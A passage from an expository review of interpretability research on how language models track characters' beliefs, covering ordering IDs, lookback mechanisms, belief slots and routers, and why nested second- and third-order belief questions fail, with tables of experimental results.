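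A pointer to "pie" and the answer "pie" would look the same in this experiment, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual so that Ann loved cod, which the original text never mentions. Copying the state before retrieval did not make the model output "cod", because the original text had nothing for the pointer to refer to. The model did output "cod" when they copied the state one layer later, because by then the state contained the word itself.

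With 20 pairs, the positional signal almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last pairs. In the middle of the list it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the remaining answers came from pairs close to the right one, so the model seemed to locate the right pair roughly. Where the positional signal was weak, the model also relied on the other two signals. The lexical signal mattered most when the answer was the last item in its group, and the reflexive signal when it was the first.

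Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned this into a formula for the score of the answer from pair i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R].

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the pairs that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. The positional term is a bell curve whose width σ depends on the place in the list, and the other two terms each add a fixed amount to a single pair. The formula's predictions scored about 0.95 for similarity to the answer probabilities of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, where 1 means identical. A rule using only position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every pair as equally likely.

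The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The positional signal for pairs in the middle of the list weakened steadily as the list grew from three pairs to 20. Adding up to 500 tokens of filler between pairs blurred it further and weakened the lexical signal too. The weak positional signal in the middle may partly explain why GPT-4 did better on long Hi-ToM stories when the answer was the first or last container mentioned, although nobody has examined GPT-4's internal workings on those stories.

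### Bob's bottle and Carla's cup

Prakash and colleagues found that models also use ordering IDs to answer questions about what characters believe. Their dataset, CausalToM, consists of short stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee.

The model must state what a character believes a container holds. According to the prompt, characters have beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, and the answer is "unknown" when a character has no belief about the container. For example, Bob believes the bottle contains beer but has no belief about the cup, so the model should answer "unknown" when asked what he believes is in the cup.

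In stories that follow this pattern, a researcher can change a name, a container or a drink without changing anything else, which is hard to do in more natural stories. Some versions add sentences about who can see whom. Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models and studied the three that scored above 80% both with and without these sentences. The last row shows one of the models they left out.

| Model | No sentences about who can see whom, % correct | With such sentences, % correct |
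|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96 | 91 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88 | 97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72 | 31 |

The basic operation in their account is the lookback, in which a model makes two copies of a code. It keeps one copy, the address, at an earlier token beside information that may be useful later, and moves the other, the pointer, to a later token. When the pointer matches the address, attention brings the information forward to the later token.

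For the question "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?", the steps are as follows.

1. The model gives every character, container and drink an ordering ID. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second.
2. It copies the IDs of Bob and the bottle to the word "beer", which also holds the beer's own ID. It does the same for Carla, the cup and the coffee.
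3. When the question arrives, it copies the IDs of Bob and the bottle to the last token of the prompt.
4. In the binding lookback, attention matches those IDs with the copies at "beer" and brings back the beer's ID, which amounts to "the first drink".
5. In the answer lookback, the last token uses "the first drink" to find the word "beer" and fetches the word itself.

The experiments suggest that the model fetches only the drink's number in the fourth step and needs another step to get the word "beer", although fetching the word directly would be simpler.

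### Testing each step

To separate a drink's number (first or second) from the word for it, Prakash and colleagues used a story whose answer was "coffee", the second drink. The counterfactual story introduced the characters and containers in the opposite order and used different drinks, so its answer was "tea", the first drink. They copied the last token's residual stream from the counterfactual run into the original run, one layer at a time.

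Copying the last token's state after layer 56 of Llama-3-70B made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, because that state already held the finished word. Copying it at any layer from 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At those layers, the state held a reference to "the first drink", which the model used to look up the first drink in the original story. A state that held only the word "tea" could not have produced "beer".

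To test whether the model stores codes at the drink words, researchers reversed the two sentences of the story. Bob still pours beer in the reversed version, but beer is now the second drink mentioned. They then copied the activations at each drink from the reversed story to the same word in the original. This changed the codes at each drink but not the words, and the model switched its answer to the other drink. The effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38.

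Another experiment checked that the address and the pointer come from a common source. The researchers swapped the codes at the characters and containers in the story. The swap alone had little effect, because the address and the pointer both changed and still matched. When the researchers also froze the activations at the drinks, so that only the pointer could change, the model answered with the other drink. This worked in layers 20 to 34.

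| Layers of Llama-3-70B | Tokens | What the activations contain |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and containers in the story | Their ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | Drinks | IDs of the character and container, and the drink's own ID |
| 34–52 | Last token | ID of the correct drink |
| After 56 | Last token | The drink itself |

Prakash and colleagues found similar results in the two other models when they copied whole residual streams, but they narrowed the effects down to small subspaces only in Llama-3-70B.

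The published algorithm covers questions about a character and the container that character filled, but it returns nothing when a question pairs Bob with Carla's cup. The models answer "unknown" to such questions, and changing the character's ordering ID in the question changed that answer to the name of a drink. A mismatch evidently affects the answer, but the algorithm has no step that turns a mismatch into the word "unknown".

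### When Bob can see Carla

In other versions, the story continues: "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Bob now believes that the cup contains coffee. These sentences come after the word "coffee", so the model has to connect Bob to the coffee later.

Prakash and colleagues propose that models use a "visibility lookback" when a story says who can see whom. At that sentence, the model creates a code called a visibility ID. It then places a pointer in later tokens, including those of the question, which use it to fetch information about the character who is seen.

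To test the idea, Prakash and colleagues took a story in which the character could not see the other's action and copied in activations from a story in which the character could. Copying only the visibility sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink in layers 10 to 23. Copying only the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. From layer 24 to layer 31, neither worked alone, but copying both sets of tokens did. They explain this gap by arguing that changing only one set of tokens leaves the address and the pointer mismatched. The gap would also appear if several attention heads moved the information gradually over those layers, so that either change alone affected too little of it.

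It is less clear what the later tokens fetch. When Prakash and colleagues blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences, the effect of their intervention weakened. They speculate that the model fetches the observed character's ordering ID. A question about Bob and the cup would then gain Carla's ID, which does match the address at "coffee". Their stories had only two characters, so they could not distinguish this from other possibilities.

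The models were also given stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks. All three models succeeded when the story didn't mention who could see whom, and Qwen2.5-14B used the same binding and answer lookbacks as before. None of the models consistently solved the version with visibility sentences, so the evidence for the visibility lookback comes only from stories with two characters.

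### Knowledge, ignorance and false belief

No character in CausalToM holds a false belief. Each one fills a different container and nobody changes the contents afterwards, so the correct answer is always either what the container holds or "unknown". A model must work out who has access to which fact, but it never has to distinguish a false belief from the truth. It also never has to choose between an object's old and new states, as it must when Ann moves the key from the drawer to the box.

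The evidence on false beliefs comes from experiments that Prakash and colleagues ran with Llama-3-70B on BigToM, an older test whose stories include such beliefs. In one case, the correct answer was "almond milk", the second of two states in the story. The answer to an unrelated story was "thrilling plot", the first state in that story. Copying the last token's activations in layers 33 to 51 from the unrelated story into the original made the model answer "oat milk", the first state in the original. The activations again seemed to encode the state's number, which the model used later to look up the content. Exchanging the activations for the sentences that made a belief true or false also switched the answer, at layers similar to those in CausalToM.

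Prakash and colleagues call these results preliminary because they could not repeat every experiment on BigToM's stories. They also found that the subspace holding the answer's ordering ID at the last token differed considerably between the two datasets, whereas Feng and Steinhardt's labels worked across quite different kinds of text. The two findings are compatible because they concern different tokens, but a researcher who finds an ordering ID in one set of stories cannot assume it will be in the same place in another.

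### Belief heads

A different approach is to look for the attention heads a model needs to answer questions about beliefs. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanist*, using a system of AI agents that proposes and runs its own experiments on other models. They report separate "belief heads" in Pythia-1B.

The terms "attributed belief" and "personal belief" are easy to misread. In one example, the prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, although it is in New Jersey. After this statement, an attributed-belief question asks what James believes, while a personal-belief question asks where the final really is. The attributed-belief question is first-order because it concerns only one person's belief. The prompt has already stated the answer, so the model does not have to infer it from what James saw.

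Disabling one head in layer 4 cut accuracy on attributed-belief questions from 86% to 34%. Disabling three heads in later layers cut accuracy on questions about reality from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on attributed-belief questions to 100%. Neither change greatly reduced the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Wang and colleagues also report belief heads in a larger Pythia model and in OLMo, another open model family.

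They conclude that models have separate machinery for representing other people's beliefs. A simpler explanation also fits these results. The correct answer about James's belief is the city the prompt has just mentioned, and the correct answer about reality is the city the model learned in training. A head that copies a recent city and a few heads that recall facts would produce the same results, even if none of them represented beliefs. Adding a second person with a different mistaken belief would help distinguish these explanations, because copying the latest city would then give the wrong answer for one of the two people.

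### What "Ann thinks Ben thinks" would need

Every question in CausalToM asks what one character believes a container holds, so Prakash and colleagues did not test second-order questions. Steele and colleagues did intervene on second-order questions, but they describe the mechanism as a store of content and a separate selector for whose content to read, rather than as lookbacks. We can therefore only infer whether lookbacks could handle nested beliefs from how they work on simpler questions.

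In the restaurant story, Bob can see Carla fill the cup, but she cannot see him. Adding one sentence is enough to turn the story into a test, saying either that Carla knows Bob can see her or that she is sure nobody can.

| Question | Carla knows Bob can see her | Carla is sure nobody can see her |
|---|---|---|
| What does Bob believe the cup contains? | coffee | coffee |
| What does Bob think Carla believes the cup contains? | coffee | coffee |
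| What does Carla think Bob believes the cup contains? | coffee | unknown |

The last two questions mention the same two people and the same cup, so a pointer that contained only their ordering IDs would be identical for both. To distinguish them, the pointer would also need a code for each character's role in the question, and the address would need to contain the same code for the two to match.

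A pointer with more parts also allows more partial matches. Suppose the model has stored Bob's own belief about the cup under the codes for Bob and the cup. A question about what Carla thinks Bob believes about the cup would match both codes, leaving only Carla unmatched. Attention gives a high weight to the best match, so if no complete match exists, the model might return Bob's own belief. GPT-4 made this kind of error on Hi-ToM when it gave the belief of the last character named and ignored the others, though there is no evidence that partial matching was the cause.

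The model must also record who knew who was watching. Prakash and colleagues describe the visibility lookback as connecting an observer to the person observed. With only that connection, the model would link Bob to Carla's coffee and answer "coffee" to every question in the table. To answer "unknown" in the last cell, it would have to record that Carla doesn't know Bob was watching, and use that fact only for questions about her view of Bob. At third order, it would also have to record whether Bob realises that she doesn't know.

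The same two additions would be enough for the key story if the model could also pick the latest of several matching events. When Ann and Ben put the key in the drawer together, "drawer" could receive an address for what each thinks the other believes. Ben is out of the room when Ann moves the key, so "box" could receive only Ann's address. From the clause about the window, the model would then have to record both that Ben saw Ann and that she did not notice.

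| Belief chain | What the lookbacks would find | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| [Ben] | The window clause links Ben to Ann, whose latest address for the key is at "box" | box |
| [Ben, Ann] | The same link shows that Ben saw Ann move the key | box |
| [Ann, Ben] | Ann is unaware of the link, so the latest address that matches is at "drawer" | drawer |

If a model combined simpler records only after reading the question, it would need more steps in sequence. Llama-3-70B already doesn't answer a first-order question until about layer 56 of 80, so any extra steps would have to fit between the existing ones or run in parallel with them.

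Current models may not reliably bind characters to nested beliefs. The models that Prakash and colleagues studied did poorly on first-order visibility questions about three people, and deeply nested questions usually involve more characters than that. Longer stories also put more characters and places in the middle of the sequence, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the code for order becomes less precise.

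The version in which Carla is sure nobody can see her allows a direct test if the model first answers all three questions correctly. A researcher could replace the activations at the added sentence with those from the version in which she knows about Bob. If the model records her awareness there, its answer about what Carla thinks Bob believes should change from "unknown" to "coffee", while its answer about Bob's own belief stays the same. Swapping the codes for the outer and inner characters in the question should also swap the answers "coffee" and "unknown". If those answers didn't switch, or if the answer about Bob's own belief also changed, the model would probably be using some other method.

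## Whether second-order belief reuses the first-order machinery

Lookbacks explain how some models find one character's belief, but the experiments behind them tested only first-order belief. In July 2026, Steele and colleagues tested second-order cases in two preprints, one about belief and a companion about other contexts such as paintings and memories. In one model, second-order answers drew on the same store of content as first-order answers, while in another, the second-order question had its own selector. The finding about the shared store is weaker than it looks, because it probably came from a test that a model can pass by ignoring one of the two characters.

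### One place for the colour, another for the perspective

Most of the belief preprint concerns first-order questions. In a typical item, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is red. The text ends with an unfinished sentence about what Anna thinks, what is actually true, or just the cup. When the sentence is just about the cup, models usually complete it with the real colour.

Steele and colleagues propose that a model answers such questions using two parts. A value slot holds a colour without marking whose it is. At the question, a router determines whether the model reads out the colour Anna believes or the real one. Both parts are low-rank subspaces, meaning each spans only a few directions.

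To find the slot, they used DAS to train a subspace that controls answers about Anna's belief. Then they used the same subspace, without retraining it, on questions about reality. Their score works like this:

transfer = (effect on the new question − effect of a random subspace) / (effect on the original question − effect of a random subspace).

A score of 1 means the subspace controls the new question just as well as the one it came from. For transfer between belief and reality, the score was 0.95 on Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 on Mistral-7B and 0.87 on OLMo-2-7B. Steele and colleagues quote a range of 89–95%, which leaves out OLMo-2's slightly lower average. Transfer stayed high at five depths in a smaller Qwen model, and when the items used materials instead of colours.

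The colour in the slot can come from a belief the text states or one the model infers from what Anna saw. Steele and colleagues attribute this inference to the lookback that Prakash and colleagues describe. In base models, a subspace for stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, and vice versa, with scores from 0.74 to 0.97. When the belief had to be inferred, changing which of two painters the character had watched changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief, adding a sentence about who saw what almost never changed the answer.

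High transfer between belief and reality shows that the models don't keep believed colours and real colours in separate formats, but it doesn't identify anything specific to belief. "Blue" is the same word in a clause about Anna and in a clause about the real cup, so a subspace that encoded only which colour word was present could pass the test. The location of the swap is also unclear. Steele and colleagues locate the slot at the value token, the word for the colour, but their description of the method puts the swap at the answer token, "at the moment of answering". A subspace there might encode only that the next word is "blue".

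On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the colour word distinguished belief clauses from reality clauses perfectly in every layer from 1 to 28. Information about the perspective is therefore present at that word, although the slot found there does not select between perspectives. The perfect score is unsurprising because attention can carry information about "believes" forward from a few words earlier, which is enough for the probe to separate the clauses.

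### An anchor in a different colour

To find the router, Steele and colleagues had to distinguish an intervention that changes whose colour the model reports from one that only inserts a colour. They did this with a second text, the anchor, about a different object of a different colour.

Suppose that in the main text Anna's cup is red, but she believes it is blue. The plain question asks what color the cup is, and the model normally answers "red". In the anchor, somebody believes a bowl is green. The researcher copies a low-rank part of the anchor's state into the last token of the question about the cup.

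| New answer about the cup | What the copied state did |
|---|---|
| red | nothing |
| green | it inserted the anchor's colour |
| blue | it switched the question to Anna's belief |

The models gave the equivalent of "blue" in every case, never the anchor's colour. An anchor about reality had the opposite effect, making the models answer questions about belief with the real colour. These results held on Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2, with 90 test items for each. They are much stronger evidence than the slot's transfer scores, because a subspace that held only the next word would have produced "green".

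Belief and reality had separate routers. Using either router in place of the other produced at most 0.28 of the normal effect, just under the limit of 0.30 that the researchers set before testing Mistral and OLMo-2. The belief router also worked on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when "reckons" or "is convinced" replaced "believes", so it does not depend on one verb.

To check that the models rely on these routers, Steele and colleagues also removed each one from ordinary runs, with no anchor involved.

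| Model | Question about | Normal accuracy, % | Accuracy without the matching router, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | belief | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | reality | 100 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | belief | 60 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | reality | 77 | 2 |

The answers moved towards the other perspective's colour, while removing the wrong router or a random subspace changed little. This is good evidence that both models use these directions when they process text normally, although Qwen got 40% of the belief questions wrong even before the removal. One other check failed on the Qwen models. Copying a belief anchor into a question already about belief should change nothing, but it disrupted some answers. Steele and colleagues think the anchor texts push the activations slightly outside their usual range.

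### The second-order runs

The results on nested belief are in an appendix. Steele and colleagues call them preliminary and hold them to a lower standard of evidence than the rest of the preprint.

| | Slot | Router |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B, base |
| Prompt | chat | text to complete, after worked examples |
| Colours in each item | probably two | three |
| Transfer from first order to second | 0.90 | 0.00 |
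| Transfer from second order to first | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the slot run, a subspace trained on what one character believes also controlled answers about what another character thinks that character believes. It shared about three dimensions with the subspace for the nested question. In the router run, the anchor method yielded a subspace that switched the model to the nested question's answer without inserting the anchor's colour. This subspace did not affect first-order selection, and the first-order router did not affect the nested question.

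Steele and colleagues combine these results into an account in which nested belief uses the same slot as ordinary belief but has a separate router for each order. No single model has shown both features. Few setups could answer second-order questions well enough to study, so the two runs differ in model size, tuning, prompt type and, most likely, item type. The preprint also describes nesting as "a flat re-application of one-level machinery", which fits the run that found the shared slot but not the one that found separate routers.

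The removal test covers only the first-order routers. There is no evidence yet that removing the second-order router makes a model lose its second-order answers.

### When the answer is just what Ben thinks

In the preprint's standard second-order item, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model must complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". A model that reports the cup's real colour gets this wrong, but a model that ignores "Anna thinks" gets it right, because the item assumes that Anna is right about what Ben thinks. Nothing in the text explains how she knows. GPT-4 often skipped the outer belief in this way on Hi-ToM and got the question wrong.

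If Qwen treats the nested question as a question about Ben's belief, the slot run compares two questions about Ben's belief. We would then expect transfer scores like 0.90 and 1.00, and they would not be evidence about nesting.

The items from the slot run probably had only two colours, though the appendix doesn't include them. Steele and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because it had passed the two-colour test, and they mention a three-colour item only in connection with the router. They also tested the model on a second kind of story, in which one character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and another moves it. Qwen did well on that too, but the correct answer is again the first character's own belief.

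For the router, they used what they call a deception item, which uses a separate colour for the nested belief. They don't print its wording, but an item like this would work. Anna can see that the cup is red. Ben, in another room, thinks it is blue, but he has convinced Anna that he thinks it is green.

| Question | Two-colour item | Three-colour item |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is the cup? | red | red |
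| What does Anna think? | red | red |
| What does Ben think? | blue | blue |
| What does Anna think Ben thinks? | blue | green |

With three colours, the right answer matches neither reality nor any character's own belief. If copying a state into the model makes it say "green", that state must have selected something specific to the nested question. The router result is therefore the more convincing of the two, even though it also comes from a single model.

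Even so, the model may not have inferred the nested belief. Base Qwen2.5-14B answered only 37% of the two-colour items correctly after worked examples, whereas Steele and colleagues report 96% for base models when the text states a nested belief directly. The deception item may therefore have stated what one character thinks the other believes, and the model could then have answered by finding the clause whose wording matched the question. The router could be what selects that clause, but selecting a stated belief is much easier than inferring one from who lied to whom.

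Repeating the slot run with three colours would fix the problem with Ben's belief. Even then, a high score between first-order and second-order belief, such as 0.90, would not indicate a special connection between the two, since the slot already transfers between belief and reality at 0.87 to 0.95. A low score would be more informative because it would mean that the model stores the content of nested beliefs in a different form.

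### Paintings of photographs

The companion preprint has more evidence that adding a layer to a question adds a router. Steele and colleagues studied texts in which an object has one colour in a simple context and another in a compound one. For example, Alice now believes a cup is red, but she used to believe it was blue.

| Compound context | Slot transfer | Router transfer, each direction | Models |
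|---|---|---|---|
| What Alice used to believe | 0.90 | 0.00, 0.00 | Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 (slot score from Qwen only) |
| A painting of a photograph | 0.93 | 0.00, 0.00 | Qwen2.5 and one other family |
| A photograph of a painting | 0.89 | 0.00, 0.02 | two families |
| A painting inside a belief | 0.97 | 0.00, 0.02 | Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Mistral-Small |

The pattern matches the one for nested belief and holds on more models, so the separate router on Qwen2.5-14B is less likely to be a fluke. But none of these compounds involves one person's view of another person's belief. "Used to believe" adds a time, and a painting of a photograph involves no beliefs. A model could pass all four tests by matching the extra layer of wording in a question to the clause with the same wording. Nested belief also requires tracking who knows what about whom, as in the key story.

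The researchers could not look for a router for one compound, "might believe", because the model failed to answer the questions correctly. When somebody might believe that a cup was blue but actually believed it was red, the model mostly answered "red" whether it was asked what the person might believe or what they did believe. Adding a word to a question does not guarantee that a model will treat it as a new context.

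What zero transfer means also depends on how the researchers train the router. They train it to switch between the compound question and the simple one, so it tends to capture what distinguishes the two and need not include what they share. Suppose a model represents "Anna thinks Ben thinks" as its usual code for belief plus something extra for Anna's view. The router could capture only the extra part and show no overlap with the first-order router, even though the model was using both parts. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that, for their compounds, they can show that a distinct router exists but not whether the model builds it from reusable parts, such as "belief" and "past".

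Another result in the companion preprint seems to conflict with this. A subspace trained on hypothetical statements ("If things were different, the flower would be white") also controlled answers to questions about beliefs, paintings and the past, with average transfer ranging from 0.71 to 0.89 on three models with about 3 billion parameters. It seems odd for a model to share a router between a hypothetical and a belief but not between what Alice believes and what she used to believe.

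The design of the items may explain the difference. In the tests across contexts, an object has only a real colour and one other colour, so a subspace that meant "give the colour that isn't real" would work for hypotheticals, beliefs and paintings. That instruction isn't enough for the "used to believe" items, where the model has to choose between a past belief and a present one. Steele and colleagues say it remains open whether two simple contexts, such as a painting and a belief, have separate routers when they compete directly. This matters for nested belief because what looks like a router shared by all non-real contexts might only be a switch for ignoring reality.

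### Training on one order and testing on another

Researchers can also look for shared machinery by training a model only on first-order questions. If the model reuses its first-order machinery to answer second-order questions, its answers to both kinds should improve.

Wang and Wang tested this with small transformers trained from scratch on first-order questions alone. For each of twelve settings, with four to six characters and three or four containers, they trained a network of about 370 million parameters on at least a million questions. The networks learned these almost perfectly. Without further training, they scored between 56% and 79% on second-order questions and between 38% and 69% on third-order ones. Wang and Wang compare these scores with guessing among the containers, which gives 33% or 25%, and conclude that the networks generalised spontaneously to higher orders.

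That baseline is too low. In their stories, the answer to a nested question is always something that one of the named characters actually believes. A network that ignored the nesting, picked one of the two names at random and reported that character's belief would be right half the time by picking the right person. With three containers, it would also be right in a third of the remaining cases by coincidence:

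1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 67%.

The same calculation gives the other figures in the middle row.

| | 3 containers, order 2 | 3 containers, order 3 | 4 containers, order 2 | 4 containers, order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a container, % | 33.3 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Pick a named character at random, % | 66.7 | 55.6 | 62.5 | 50.0 |
| The networks, average of six settings, % | 65.8 | 58.3 | 65.6 | 56.4 |

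On average, the networks did little or no better than picking between the characters at random. At second order, always reporting the belief of the first character named would have scored between 70% and 84%, depending on the setting, and the networks beat that in only two of the twelve settings. The largest network, with 1.1 billion parameters, scored above 80% at both orders, which is better than random picking, but the first-character rule could still account for most of its second-order score.

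Wang and Wang note that accuracy falls sharply from first order to second and then only slightly to third, and they compare this with how children develop. Random picking would also produce this pattern, with accuracy falling from 100% to 67% and then to 56%, and it would explain why adding a fourth container hardly affected the scores.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already trained on language. They trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to Hi-ToM questions of chosen orders, and then tested it on all four orders.

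| Orders in training | Order 1, % | Order 2, % | Order 3, % | Order 4, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| 1 | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 41.7 | 67.5 | 76.7 | 70.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 68.9 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

Training on first-order questions helped a little with second- and third-order questions but not with fourth-order ones. A model trained on the first three orders did best on fourth-order questions, which it had not been trained on. Sarangi and Salam think it had learned patterns in how a program generates Hi-ToM's stories rather than mastered deep nesting.

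*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) identified such a pattern, in which the answer is nearly always where the object was when the first character named in the question left the room. This rule gets 99% of third- and fourth-order questions right while ignoring every other character in the question. It also helps explain the table, because a model can learn to prefer the first of several names from second-order questions but not from first-order ones, which have only one name. The rule doesn't explain why second-order training made first-order answers so much worse.

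Zhong and colleagues looked for stories without such shortcuts and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only on first-order questions. They used narratives from the OpenToM dataset and conversations from the ToMATO dataset.

| Training on first-order questions | OpenToM, order 1, % | OpenToM, order 2, % | ToMATO, order 1, % | ToMATO, order 2, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 45.7 | 73.0 | 62.2 |
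| Showing it the correct answers | 93.0 | 65.3 | 88.1 | 81.7 |
| Rewarding it for correct answers after written reasoning | 95.0 | 74.3 | 89.3 | 84.8 |

These results are the best signs so far that first-order training carries over to second-order questions. On OpenToM, the model that learned from correct answers gained 20 points on second-order questions after training only on first-order ones, compared with 32 when Zhong and colleagues included second-order questions in its training. The model that reasoned in writing did better, but it could write out each character's view, so its score is less relevant to what happens inside the model.

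Part of the gain may come from the model getting used to a dataset's stories and style of answer, which should help with questions of any order. Sarangi and Salam's results are consistent with this. They trained on three other datasets, all of which include nested questions or false beliefs, and accuracy on OpenToM's second-order location questions stayed between 39% and 46%, close to where it started. None of these training studies looked for a slot or a router, so they can't show whether a model that improved on second-order questions was using its first-order machinery.

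### What third order could settle

The evidence leaves two main possibilities. A model might have one perspective selector that it applies repeatedly, finding Anna's view first and then Ben's view within it. Or it might learn a separate selector for each order, as Steele and colleagues suggest in describing a family of routers indexed by order. The separate router on Qwen2.5-14B is weak evidence for the second possibility, because their training method could have missed whatever the two routers share. A swap at one layer could also miss a selector that the model applies again at a later layer.

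A selector for each order would not be enough, because it could not tell "Anna thinks Ben thinks" from "Ben thinks Anna thinks". A simple check would be to train a router on one of these questions and test it on the other. If it works equally well on both, it may encode order, but if it works only on the question it was trained on, it is not "order-indexed".

Third-order questions would distinguish the two accounts more clearly, as long as each order has a different answer. Suppose the cup is red. Ben thinks it is blue but tells Anna he thinks it is green. Carol has already told Anna that Ben thinks it is brown, and Anna believes Carol. Ben doesn't know what Carol said and is sure Anna believes him.

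| Question | Order | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is the cup? | 0 | red |
| What does Ben think? | 1 | blue |
| What does Anna think Ben thinks? | 2 | brown |
| What does Ben think Anna thinks Ben thinks? | 3 | green |

The two accounts make different predictions about a model that can answer all four questions.

| Test | One selector, applied repeatedly | A separate selector for each order |
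|---|---|---|
| Remove the first-order router during the third-order question | The model no longer answers "green" | The model still answers "green" |
| Remove the third-order router during the shallower belief questions | "Blue" and "brown" are lost too | "Blue" and "brown" survive |
| Train only on first- and second-order questions without shortcuts | Third-order answers improve as well | Third-order answers improve little |
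| Ask ever deeper questions | Accuracy falls as the model runs out of layers | Accuracy falls at orders that are rare in training |

A model that builds each selector from reusable parts would fall between the columns. Removing the part for belief would damage answers at every order, while removing the part for an extra character would damage only answers to deeper questions. The model could also answer third-order questions without being trained on them, because it would already have the parts.

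Researchers could test whether second-order belief depends on the first-order router without waiting for a model that can handle third order. They could remove the router from Qwen2.5-14B while it answers the three-colour question about what one character thinks another believes. The published swaps show that the router can't produce the nested answer by itself, but they don't show whether the model can produce that answer without it.

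## Where deeply nested questions go wrong inside a model

Experiments on lookbacks, slots and routers mostly study questions that models answer correctly. Models usually get deeply nested questions wrong, and this could happen in three main ways. Suppose someone asks a model where Ann thinks Ben thinks the key is, and it wrongly answers "box". The model may never have worked out what Ann thinks Ben believes. It may have retrieved the wrong evidence, such as the sentence in which Ann moves the key. Or it may be able to find the answer only when the prompt spells out the steps.

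Different failures can produce the same wrong answer. A model that never forms the nested belief still has to name a place, and it will probably take one from a sentence about a simpler belief. An answer that matches Ann's own belief could therefore come from faulty retrieval or from reasoning that stopped after working out what Ann believes.

### Which paragraph an answer comes from

The most direct evidence on retrieval comes from You and colleagues, who studied how Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B answer HopToM questions without written reasoning. They compared each wrong answer with the answers to the question's shorter prefixes, such as [Ann] and [Ann, Ben] for [Ann, Ben, Carol]. On certified fourth-order questions, which have a separate settling event for every layer, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen3's matched the answer to a shorter prefix.

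Such matches can also happen by chance. If a story mentions five wrong places and three of them are answers to the shallower questions, a model that picks a wrong place at random will match 60% of the time. Gemma's 75% is only modestly above that rate, and Qwen3's 50% is below it.

You and colleagues then blocked attention from the question and answer tokens to one paragraph of the story at a time. They measured how much this lowered the log-probability of the model's original answer, in nats. Each drop of one nat divides the probability by e, or about 2.7.

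| Answers examined | Paragraph hidden | Gemma, drop in nats | Qwen3, drop in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The one that settles the full question | 16.7 | 12.1 |
| Correct | One that settles a shorter prefix | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct | All that settle shorter prefixes | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Correct | The same number of random paragraphs | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Matching a shallower prefix | The one that settles that prefix | 12.6 | 11.2 |
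| Matching a shallower prefix | The one that settles the full question | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Without the deciding paragraph, a correct answer became about 18 million times less probable for Gemma and about 180,000 times less probable for Qwen3. The last two rows cover 214 of Gemma's errors and 187 of Qwen3's. The paragraph that settles the shallower prefix had the largest effect in 81% of those Gemma errors and 90% of those Qwen3 errors. You et al. conclude that the models had selected evidence for the wrong perspective.

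The experiment shows clearly where the models get their answers, but not why they give those answers. If a model answers "box", the word most likely comes from the paragraph where somebody puts the key in the box. Hiding that paragraph would make "box" much less probable even if the answer had been random. A stronger test would change the shallower belief and leave the nested one unchanged. For example, if Gemma wrongly reports Ann's own belief, a researcher could add a later scene in which the key is moved and Ann sees it, knowing that Ben doesn't. Gemma's wrong answer should then change to the key's new location.

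The small effects of hiding the other paragraphs are also less informative than they look, because even a model that considered every character's view could show almost no drop. In the key story, deleting the sentence where Ann moves the key to the box leaves the [Ann, Ben] answer as "drawer". The same applies to HopToM's certified questions, because the events that settle shorter prefixes come after the one that settles the full question, so removing them doesn't change the right answer.

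At second order, most wrong answers instead give the belief of the last character named. For [Ann, Ben], that is Ben's own belief. This error ignores the first name, whereas a shallower-prefix error ignores one or more of the last names. You et al. say that models answering directly tend to stop short while tracing the chain back. That fits the fourth-order errors, but at second order the models seem to skip the outer character, as GPT-4 often did on Hi-ToM.

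### From each name to the answer

You and colleagues also traced how the names in a question affect the answer. They used pairs of third-order questions that differ in one name, such as "Ann thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks" and "Ann thinks Dan thinks Carol thinks". They copied the residual stream from one run into the other at a single token and layer, then checked whether the answer switched.

You et al. found little sign of a model working through the chain one character at a time. A model that did so might combine Ann with Ben at the word "Ben", then add Carol at "Carol". Copying the state at "Carol" would then carry over information about the earlier names. Instead, information about the changed name moved from that name to the final token, at similar depths whether the name came first, second or third. Copying the state at the other names had little effect, apart from a weak signal at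 later names when the first name changed.

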